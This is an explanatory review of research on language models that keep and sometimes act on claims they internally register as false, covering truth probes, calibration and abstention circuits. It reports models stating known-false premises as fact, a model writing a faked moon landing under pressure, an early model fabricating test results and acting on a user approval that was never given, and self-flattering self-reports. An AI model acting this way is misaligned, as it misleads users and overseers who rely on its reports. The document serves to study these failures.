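# Acting correctly while known-false internal content persists in AI systems

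## What it means to know that content is false and not act on it

Known-false content is a claim that a large language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece) stores, represents or outputs even though a stated test shows that the model registers it as false. The model acts correctly if it keeps the claim out of its answers and decisions, even if the claim remains in the model. Similarly, some psychiatric patients recognise a voice as a symptom and do not obey it, though they continue to hear it.

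A model can correct a false claim in one context and still act on it in another. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to describe the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008". The model replied that the date was wrong and that the car reached customers in 2012. The researchers then put the same request inside a routine task, in which the user was writing a literature review, wanted formal academic prose formatted in LaTeX, and told the model to keep to exactly what the request outlined. This time DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 2008 as the year of the car's public debut and described its features.

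Chen and colleagues tested eight models on 300 false premises. Each model went along with some of the premises it had corrected in isolation once they were embedded in a task, from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% (259 of 289) for GPT-5.1. The high figures overstate how often a user would encounter the problem, because a premise counted if the model failed on any one of up to ten differently worded tasks. In a separate experiment using the full task wording, DeepSeek-V3.2 complied outright on 60% of premises, GPT-5.1 on 30% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 4%. The wording also discouraged extra comment, so a model that added no correction was partly following instructions. That might excuse not mentioning the error, but it is a weaker excuse for stating false information, such as a wrong date, as fact.

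### How a model computes, and how researchers read it

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" as an example. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a long series of computing steps called layers. At every layer, the numbers for later tokens incorporate information from earlier ones. The numbers at a given layer make up the model's internal state, which many papers call activations or hidden states.

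The model uses the last layer's output to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. It converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. If only two tokens existed, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 88% and 12%. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

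The weights are the numbers that determine how the model processes text. Training repeatedly adjusts them slightly to make the actual next token in the training text more probable. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same between conversations, while the model's internal state depends on the text it is processing.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's internal state. To build one for truth, researchers run many sentences labeled true or false through the model, record the numbers that make up its internal state for each, and train the classifier to predict the label from those numbers, without access to the sentence.

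AUROC measures how well such a score ranks cases. Suppose a probe gives two false claims falsity scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two true claims 0.7 and 0.2. The false claim scores higher in three of the four pairs of a false and a true claim, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be correct. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, found confidence near 100% almost regardless of accuracy. A model can also be poorly calibrated even if it always gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. If it reported 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one, it would have an AUROC of 1, but its percentages would be misleading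 if taken literally.

### Where the false claim sits

False content can be in a model's weights, internal state, prompt or output. The user had put the Tesla date in the prompt.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) put false content into models' weights by training them on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models then played a game in which a fixed rule picked one of eight city cards using only their answers to yes-or-no questions, so a changed pick could come only from changed answers. At a moderate dose of false training, the smallest model still ranked the true capital above the false one for 15 of 33 facts. Yet those 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the pick moved from the true capital to the false one. For comparison, two models with truthful training differed in this way on about three boards.

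Tian and Rizoiu also retrained models on the true capitals. Afterwards the models preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the game ended on the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance. Models with no earlier false training reached 88.4% after the same correction. The retrained models rarely acted on "Berlin", though. The false capital won on only 25 of 825 boards, and most of the other errors look like a general loss of the ability to answer the game's questions.

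Output is a separate place where false content can appear, because a model can invent a claim that nobody gave it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a coding session in which an early version of the model could not run code but wrote that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. Anthropic used a second system to translate the model's internal states into written descriptions, and this system described the result as fabricated at those tokens.

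The same analysis found false content in the internal state itself. In some transcripts, the model took a consequential step that the user had not asked for, and the descriptions of its internal state represented the user as having approved it. Nothing in Anthropic's account shows that the model registered the approval as false, so this does not count as known-false content.

### Three links between the falsehood and the right action

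A model acts correctly only if it registers that the content is false, that changes its decision, and the decision holds when a user or an instruction pushes the model to act on the falsehood.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) gives evidence on whether models register that content is false. It placed facts in a marked block of the prompt and measured falsity from the model's internal state. In a model without special training, the falsity reading was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After two rebuttals, that model still held the false facts in only 0.6% of conversations. Models trained further to accept such facts held them in 47–55% of conversations, and their falsity readings were close to zero. The training may have removed the registration of falsity, or only moved it to where the measurement no longer detects it.

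In the Tesla case, the failure seems to occur at the second link, between registration and decision. Chen and colleagues examined 134 false premises that the model Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they were presented alone but accepted inside a task. The model's internal state at the false claim was nearly identical in both settings, and it assigned the claim's words about the same probability. Because both measurements compare a false claim with itself rather than with a true claim, they show that the task wording barely changed how the model encoded the claim, but not that the model encoded it as false.

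The knowledge-action gap is the difference between what researchers can read from a model's internal state and what its output reflects. Comparisons of behaviour alone also suggest such a gap. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements in five languages. Most of the models pushed back less when a user asked for reading material on the statement than when a user asked whether it was true, although the two Qwen models showed little difference. Across all requests for reading material, 65.3% of replies contained some pushback. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that models could recognise science questions as faulty but still answered them without checking.

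Under pressure, a model can act on content it knows is false. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on a benchmark that first elicits a model's view and then pushes the model to contradict it. On the operator's instructions, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it recognised that the claim was false and went ahead partly because it judged the request "low-harm". Mythos 5.1 contradicted itself more often than other recent Claude models, so newer models are not necessarily better at resisting this pressure.

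Behaviour alone often cannot show whether a model failed to recognise false content or recognised it and acted on it anyway. The device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that do not exist. The audit attributes this to a failure to recognise the bad questions, but a model that recognised them and answered anyway would have produced the same figures.

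### Being unsure and registering a falsehood

Most research on abstention (declining to answer or act) studies models that lack an answer. But a model that registers a claim as false has evidence against it, and saying "I don't know" would hide that evidence from the user.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) precisely distinguishes statements a model treats as false from those it treats as neither true nor false. A model treats a statement as true if the statement's probability given K, what the model has retained from training, reaches a threshold. It treats the statement as false if the probability of the negation given K reaches a threshold. If both fall short, the statement is neither true nor false for the model. "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador" is false, and a model that has learned where Dharān is can treat it as false. "The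 city of Staakess is located in Marbate" uses invented names, so training supports neither the statement nor its negation.

A probe with only two classes has to label the Staakess sentence true or false, and it will often do so confidently. Without calibration, a score of 0.5 could mean either that the model's internal state favors neither label or that the probe cannot separate the classes at that point in the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models and found a signal for "neither" that was distinct from both truth and falsehood. So a low truth score does not by itself establish that a model represents a claim as false.

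A claim can also lack support without being false. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added invented premises to arithmetic problems. Given the premise that a man called Jones was born in Ohio, the model answered that the problem contained no financial information and that it could not work out a total in dollars. Given the premise that Jones sells each item for $3, which was also absent from the problem, it computed $42. Unlike the Tesla date, the invented price contradicts nothing, and a user may stipulate a price. Madiraju accepts that the answer can be sound conditional reasoning. His test with a wrong number inserted into a chain of working is closer to the Tesla date, since the model could have checked the number against the problem. It flagged the error 34% of the time.

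### What "know" and "believe" can mean for a model

One sense of belief concerns what a model states. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in treating a model as believing something if, when asked directly, it consistently says so or says things that fit with it. By this definition, DeepSeek-V3.2 believes that the Model S launched in 2012.

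On Herrmann and Levinstein's account, a model has something like a belief if it internally marks a sentence as true or false and uses that mark in working out what to write. They set four conditions, which are accuracy, coherence between related claims, uniformity across subjects, and use. Each is a matter of degree. Use matters most for known-false content, because if a probe could read a falsity signal that never affected any output, this account would give little reason to call the signal a belief.

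A third approach looks at action. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from the view that a system has beliefs if its actions can be predicted well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. They gave each model 16 questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments. They used some of the responses to infer the model's degree of belief in each case as a single number, then used that number to predict the other responses. For the most capable models, the other responses were ranked correctly in roughly 80–95% of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable.

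This is good evidence that belief is a useful idea for predicting what capable models do, at least in decisions that depend on a single yes-or-no unknown. A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that the model believes anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, finds no strong evidence that models have genuine intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about something. It argues that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, it does not follow that the model has a mind that means them.

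According to an older objection, a language model knows nothing because it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some matters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also criticizes attempts to debunk talk of minds in models. Herrmann and Levinstein's reply removes the objection in principle, but only experiments can settle whether any given model tracks the truth.

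Experimenters do not need a theory of belief. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false, and accept any of three kinds of evidence for the belief. The conversation may contain clear proof, such as a test result that the model then misreports. The model may give the opposite answer once the experimenter removes the pressure, as in the Tesla case. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact. They concede that belief is hard to establish in general. Oddly, their definition also allows a knowing falsehood to be true if the model is wrong about the facts.

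### A toy example

The following numbers are invented. A false claim persists in 100 cases, and the model registers it as false in 80 of them.

| | Holds back | Acts on the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers the claim as false | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Does not register it | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| All cases | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The model holds back in 75% of the cases it registers (60 of 80) and in 65% of all cases. These rates measure different things, so a study that reports one cannot replace a study that reports the other. Based on the table, the overall rate would rise to 85% if the model held back in every case it already registers, but only to 75% if it registered all 100 claims and still held back in 75% of them.

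The gap between 75% with registration and 25% without it does not prove that registration causes the restraint. Blatant falsehoods may be easier to register and also easier to refuse for some unrelated reason. To test the causal link, an experimenter has to change the internal state and see whether the decision changes. Refusals that give way under pressure also need to be counted separately. If 15 of the 65 refusals gave way when the user insisted, the final refusal rate would be 50%.

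The table includes only false claims, so a model that refused to use any claim would score 100 out of 100. Suppose the 100 false claims arrive among 900 true ones, and a model that refuses to use 65 of the false claims also refuses to use 10% of the true ones. It then makes 90 needless refusals and 65 useful ones.

Attempts to make models more cautious have made them worse at answering ordinary questions. Madiraju told a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, to decide before responding whether to answer, ask for more information or reject the question. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and correct rejection of contradictory questions fell from 30% to 5%. That was one prompt on one model, but *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) also found that weak checking of premises makes ordinary question answering worse. The device model in *Confidently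 Wrong, Silently So* erred towards answering too often. It needlessly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, but it abstained on only 30.9% of questions with a false premise.

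## Reading from a model's internal state whether it registers a falsehood

Because a model's output alone often cannot show whether it registers a claim as false, researchers turn to truth probes.

### How to build a truth probe

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected statements to train truth probes. They used about 1,200 for each of four kinds of truth: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within works of fiction. Half of these statements were true and half were false. A fifth set contained 4,000 short descriptions of behaviour, labeled ethical or unethical.

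They ran each statement through Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, and averaged the model's internal state at layer 33 over the statement's tokens. This turned each statement into a list of 8,192 numbers. Middle layers tend to work best, as *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found when it compared four types of probe.

Logistic regression turns such a list into a probability. It multiplies each number x by its own weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total z into a number between 0 and 1:

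z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose an internal state had only two numbers, 1.5 and −0.5, and the probe had weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −0.5. Then z = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the probe gives the statement an 88% probability of being true. Training sets the weights and the constant to maximize the probability of the correct labels. The weights define a direction in the space of internal states, which many papers call a truth direction.

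A probe with 8,192 weights can nearly always fit the labels of 1,200 training statements perfectly, even if the labels are random, so it has to be tested on statements it was not trained on. Ying and colleagues split each set into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for every part. The AUROC was above 0.95 for every kind of truth.

Even this test is weak if the true and false statements differ in wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 with a classifier that saw only combinations of letters and words. On statements comparing the sizes of numbers, the text classifier was right 97–99% of the time, so a probe that does well there reveals little about the model. New topics are a better test. After training on the number comparisons, the text classifier scored 49% on statements about Spanish translations,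 while the probes reached 97%. Garg calls the text classifier's score the floor and calculates the fraction of the gap between the floor and a perfect score that the probe closes: (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94.

The probes that Ying and colleagues trained on one kind of truth also worked on the other four, but they failed on a case that closely resembles acting on known-false content. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note in which a user claimed expertise and favored a particular answer. Probes trained on ordinary statements could barely separate the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer from those in which it kept its own (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well, so the internal state contained information that the ordinary truth probes did not detect.

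Some of those switches may not have been lies. Being told that a mathematician with a PhD prefers answer A gives a model some reason to revise its estimate, and if it did, it would not register A as false. Probes trained on other kinds of truth also detected the switches less well after the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was trained as a chat assistant, with AUROC falling from 0.74 to 0.62.

### Where probes and outputs disagree

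The first truth probes date from 2022 and 2023. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Burns and colleagues separated true from false statements without labels, Azaria and Mitchell trained a nonlinear classifier, and Marks and Tegmark found directions that worked across topics and sentence structures. Later work found that probes trained only on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones.

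Early probes were often more accurate than the models' own answers, which led some researchers to conclude that models lie. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On one set of true and false claims, GPT-J was right 50.4% of the time and the probe 71.0%. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the figures were 61.8% and 62.5%. On two of the three question sets, the probe and the model rarely both gave high-confidence answers that conflicted, and most disagreements came from questions on which one of them had low confidence.

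The comparison also favored the probes because they had learned from many labeled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers beat the probe's on two of the three sets.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) developed a stricter way to compare what a model holds internally with what it expresses. For each question, the researchers gather right and wrong answers and score each one. Knowledge of the question, K, is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. They compute K once from the model's output probabilities and once from a probe. If the probe gives a clearly higher K than every output-based score, the model has hidden knowledge.

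The example question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives scores from the model Gemma-2-9B for two right and three wrong answers.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true when asked | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
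| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| **K** | | **2/6** | **3/6** | **6/6** |

Two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and three wrong ones ("BMW", "BMW Group" and "BMW engines") make six pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. When each answer is scored by the model's probability of writing it, "Volvo" outscores "BMW Group" and "BMW engines" but not "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" outscores none of them, so K is 2/6. Asking the model whether each answer is true raises K to 3/6, with the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counted as a failure. The probe ranks all six pairs correctly. The original example has a fourth wrong answer, "Stellantis", which changes the three scores to 3/8, 5/8 and 8/8.

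Gekhman and colleagues tested this method on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the true answer if it had not come up. The probe gave a higher K than any output-based score for every model and every type of question. On average its K was 40% higher in relative terms, which would mean, for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

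In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. In 7.2% of the questions, the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%.

These results show that a model can hold a correct answer that it almost never gives. But K depends only on the order of the scores, so the results do not show that the model registers its wrong answer as false. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked all five answers correctly but gave each of the two right answers less than a 50% chance of being right, so a yes-or-no reading of it would have rejected all five.

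How much knowledge is hidden also depends on how researchers question the model. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models of up to about 15 billion weights on multiple-choice questions. On three benchmarks of general knowledge, reading the answer from the internal state was 3.4 to 26.0 points less accurate than the model's own choice among lettered options, in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. In 34 of the 36, the internal reading was more accurate than scoring each option by the probability of its text.

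The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that a model's internal state is a better guide to what it knows than its probability of writing an answer. This advantage shrinks or disappears when the model is asked to judge a given answer. In the *Inside-Out* experiments, too, asking the model whether an answer was true gave the best output-based score in every setting. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found that the correct answer is often among a model's high-probability candidates even when the model answers wrongly or says it is unsure. Some of the knowledge a model doesn't express can therefore be detected without a probe.

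The exception in Armstrong and colleagues' study was TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, where the internal reading beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. This is the study's best evidence that models repeat claims they internally mark as false. But a reading based on the answers without the questions kept 96% of the accuracy, so most of the signal may reflect how true each answer sounds by itself. The advantage also disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B.

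### Probes and stated confidence

A model whose internal state registers an error might still warn the user by stating low confidence. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested this with arithmetic. They generated 500 problems of two to four steps and made 1,400 worked solutions, 900 of which had a wrong result planted in an earlier step. Some of these results were off by one, some were ten times too large, and others came from using the wrong operation. Five model set-ups of 3 to 8 billion weights then continued from these solutions.

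Probes separated corrupted from clean solutions with an AUROC of at least 0.985 in every set-up, while no uncertainty measure based on output probabilities exceeded 0.70. The four set-ups without extended reasoning produced 258 solutions each, and none contained any hedging. When asked for a confidence score, the model gave only two values, and its error rate was about the same at both.

The probe result is less impressive than it looks. Goel and colleagues averaged the numbers for all the tokens at layer 0, before the model has done any computing, and a probe on this average already reached an AUROC of about 0.91. The average reflects only which tokens the text contains, so the probe could detect most of the errors from the wording and digits alone. Two other results suggest that this isn't the full explanation. Probes detected types of error they had never seen in training with an AUROC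 above 0.91, and a probe on the last token alone was at chance at layer 0 but rose sharply at layer 1.

The same probes could not predict which planted errors would spoil the final answer (AUROC 0.47–0.53). The models solved only 23–31% of the problems without planted errors, or 13% with extended reasoning, so there were few right answers for an error to spoil. Still, an alarm that goes off whenever the probe detects an error would not separate the errors that spoil the answer from the harmless ones.

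Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared models' stated confidence with confidence read from their hidden states by a probe. They used factual questions and two models trained to reason at length before answering. Their main measure was expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the difference between the confidence and the share of right answers in each group, so zero is perfect. On questions about obscure entities, Qwen3-14B was right 26.7% of the time. Its stated confidence had an error of 0.529, while a probe trained on a different question set had an error of 0.014. Across four question sets and both models, the probe's error was 5 to 38 times lower.

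A better-calibrated probe can still miss wrong answers. In one case the model named York, instead of Glasgow, as the first British European City of Culture, with a stated confidence of 85. The probe still gave York a 66.5% chance of being right. Xi and colleagues found that their probe mainly identifies which questions a model can answer. Among different answers to the same question, it ranked right above wrong with an AUROC of only about 0.65. Their probe reads the internal state just before the model writes its answer, whereas the *Inside-Out* probe reads it afterward and so has more information available.

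Forecasting shows a similar pattern. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time.

Stated confidence may be a separate signal from the internal one, not a noisy copy of it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in the internal state that predicts accuracy and another that predicts stated confidence. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. This is weaker evidence of separate signals than it seems, because internal states barely vary along most of their thousands of dimensions, and the ordinary cosine weights all dimensions equally. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine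 predicted only moderately well whether one truth probe works on another's data (R² of 0.56), while a version weighted by how the states vary predicted it almost perfectly (0.98).

Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion, though. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites evidence from several models that a model's stated confidence is a better predictor of whether it will commit to an answer or abstain than of whether the answer is right. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for the parts of the model that determine whether it commits or abstains.

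### Errors that look like knowledge

Probes may detect whether a model is recalling something rather than whether what it recalls is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish two kinds of hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. An unassociated hallucination occurs when a model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston still completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". An associated hallucination rests on something the model has learned. For example, a model may write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text. The same link produces the correct answer when the question is where he studied.

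The researchers sorted errors into these groups by blocking attention between the person's name and the end of the prompt, then measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. Attention is the mechanism through which later tokens take in information from earlier ones. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. In LLaMA-3-8B, this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

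Probes on LLaMA-3-8B separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91–0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.58–0.69. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. Training LLaMA to refuse was also less effective for associated errors. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new ones, but it also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones.

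In this data 84% of the errors were unassociated, but the share depends on how obscure the questions are. Unassociated errors made up 94% of all answers about the least popular subjects and 34% of those about the most popular, where another 14% were associated errors. For users who ask about famous people and places, a larger share of the errors will therefore be associated ones, which probes miss.

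Neither kind of error is clearly known-false content. Probes find little sign that a model registers a problem when it makes an associated error. When it makes an unassociated error, its internal state reflects that it has nothing to recall, which is closer to Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's "neither true nor false" class than to a registered falsehood.

Cheang and colleagues' result is limited to two fairly small models and short factual completions. Their cut-off for an associated error is strict, so some of the unassociated errors may also rest on real associations. The Volvo example suggests that a probe can sometimes detect associated errors. The link between B58 and BMW is real and misleads the model, yet the probe ranked both Volvo answers above the BMW ones. However, the probe could compare several answers, while a detector in ordinary use usually has only one.

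### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When Goel and colleagues had the models redo the corrupted step, the share of solutions that the probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but the answers did not become more accurate overall. They conclude that they have shown that the error is readable, but not that it drives the answer.

Ying and colleagues tested the causal link more directly by changing the model's internal state along truth directions. Pushing it along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing it along the direction common to all kinds of truth made performance slightly worse. The most general truth signal may therefore play no part in producing truthful answers, even though it is the most attractive one for a lie detector.

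A probe can also learn the task on its own. Suppose the internal state recorded only which city and country a sentence mentions. A flexible enough probe could learn from the labels which cities belong to which countries, and then classify the sentences correctly even though the model had never compared the city with the country. Garg notes that probes can be accurate even on networks with random weights. Using simple linear probes and testing them on new topics reduces this risk.

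Probes may also succeed because of quirks in the data. Servedio (2025) argues that many studies of truth probes use unrealistic, synthetic statements, so their results may not carry over to text that a model writes itself. Garg found an extreme case outside truth probing. Published probes identified a chat user's age, gender, education and social status with 94–98% accuracy, but a classifier given only the conversation text reached 92–98%.

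*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a test for such quirks, in which a classifier trained on word frequencies and text length predicted the model's checks and corrections barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56–0.59). Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the difference in text by comparing two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, where the denial is a lie for one and true for the other. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe trained mainly on statements contradicting earlier parts of a conversation told the two apart with an AUROC of 99.5%. Wording cannot explain this result, so it is some of the strongest evidence that a model's internal state can register a falsehood.

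Even a good probe may follow the model's current answer instead of the truth. *Not One Belief* fitted a probe on a model's first answer, left it unchanged, and tracked its reading after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading followed whichever answer the model settled on. So if a user talks a model out of a correct answer, this kind of probe may show no conflict with the new answer. This could be because the model has changed its view or because the probe only measured which answer the model favored.

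### What models can say about themselves

Asking a model what it knows is easier than building a probe. Psychologists call a person's sense of whether they can answer a question the feeling of knowing. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for an equivalent by asking models "Can you answer this question correctly?" They divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", then checked how well this score predicted whether the model's answer was right. The AUROC ranged from 0.52, close to guessing, for a model with half a billion weights to 0.82 for one with 32 billion.

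When Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but this self-judgement got worse in six. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 39% to 51% correct, while the AUROC of its self-judgement fell from 0.74 to 0.52. Further training on the self-judgement repaired it in every model and kept most of the new knowledge. Fu and colleagues also restored parts of a disrupted internal state to see which ones the self-judgement depended on. These were mostly in layers about two-thirds of the way through the model, whereas earlier work had traced factual recall to layers about one-third of the way through.

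Predicting one's own behaviour is harder than judging a single question. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 model set-ups behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure and tool misuse, and asked each model to predict its own results. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushes back. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject. The other models' average results were a better predictor of the subjects in which it would give in (correlation 0.37).

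Across all nine evaluations, the correlation between a model's description of its behaviour and its actual behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the model could see the exact test questions. But the model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with its own behaviour, and other models' answers about themselves had a correlation of 0.35. Models seem to describe how AI assistants usually behave, without special access to their own tendencies. They were also biased in their own favour, predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

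Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are more capable than the smaller models, described themselves no more accurately. Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped it predict that particular behaviour. The training also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing what it used to do.

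## Why an answer the model registers as unsupported still comes out

When a model's internal state carries signs that a question has no answer, the model still has to turn those signs into a refusal. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* traced this step in September 2026 by examining the moment just before a model begins its reply. The researchers call an answer given despite these signs an unsupported commitment, and they regard it as a failure of control, not of knowledge.

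### The margin between answering and abstaining

The researchers divided the models' vocabulary into two sets. The abstaining set contains 17 tokens that begin replies such as "Unclear from the given context". The answering set contains every other token. They then defined a margin:

margin = highest logit among answering tokens − highest logit among abstaining tokens

If the best answering token is "Yes" with a logit of 9 and the best abstaining token is "Unfortunately" with a logit of 7, the margin is 2 and the model leans toward answering. A negative margin means it leans toward abstaining. The margin depends only on the first token of the reply, but its sign matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of full replies.

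The study covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, some answerable and some not. In the first dataset, the unanswerable questions are open ones, such as unsolved research problems. In the second, they come with a passage that does not contain the answer. In the third, they require several documents, one of which is missing.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset. But 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, which means the models leaned toward answering them. On average, the models also leaned toward abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions. Qwen 9B erred mostly toward abstaining. It abstained on 45% of answerable questions and answered only 11% of unanswerable ones.

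### Which components set the margin

A model builds its final internal state by addition. Its components are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which process each token's numbers separately. Each component adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes the logits. The margin is therefore a sum too:

margin = b + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

Here v₁ is how much the first component's output raises the logit of the best answering token relative to that of the best abstaining token, and so on for all K components. The term b covers whatever does not come from a component. Models rescale the total before computing the logits, so the split is exact only if that rescaling stays fixed.

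Llama 3B answered yes, with a margin of 7.94, when asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. A single feed-forward block in layer 19 contributed +8.27, while blocks in layers 21 and 27 contributed −2.29 and −2.73. Without the layer 19 contribution, and with everything else unchanged, the margin would have been −0.33 and the model would have leaned toward abstaining.

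In practice everything else does not stay unchanged, because later components respond to earlier ones. The researchers therefore used a method called gating, which tests many components together:

1. They shortlisted 72 to 87 components per model and gave each a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output.
2. They left the model's weights alone and trained only the gates, so as to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
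3. They continued this training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate.

A component counted as commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. Components whose gates followed the pressure both times made little difference. The components that mattered form the commit-abstain circuit, which contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

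The two names are stronger than the method supports. Gating sorts components by whether they contribute more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, whatever the sign of the contribution. In the paper's own example, a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as abstention-promoting, even though it pushes toward an answer in both cases.

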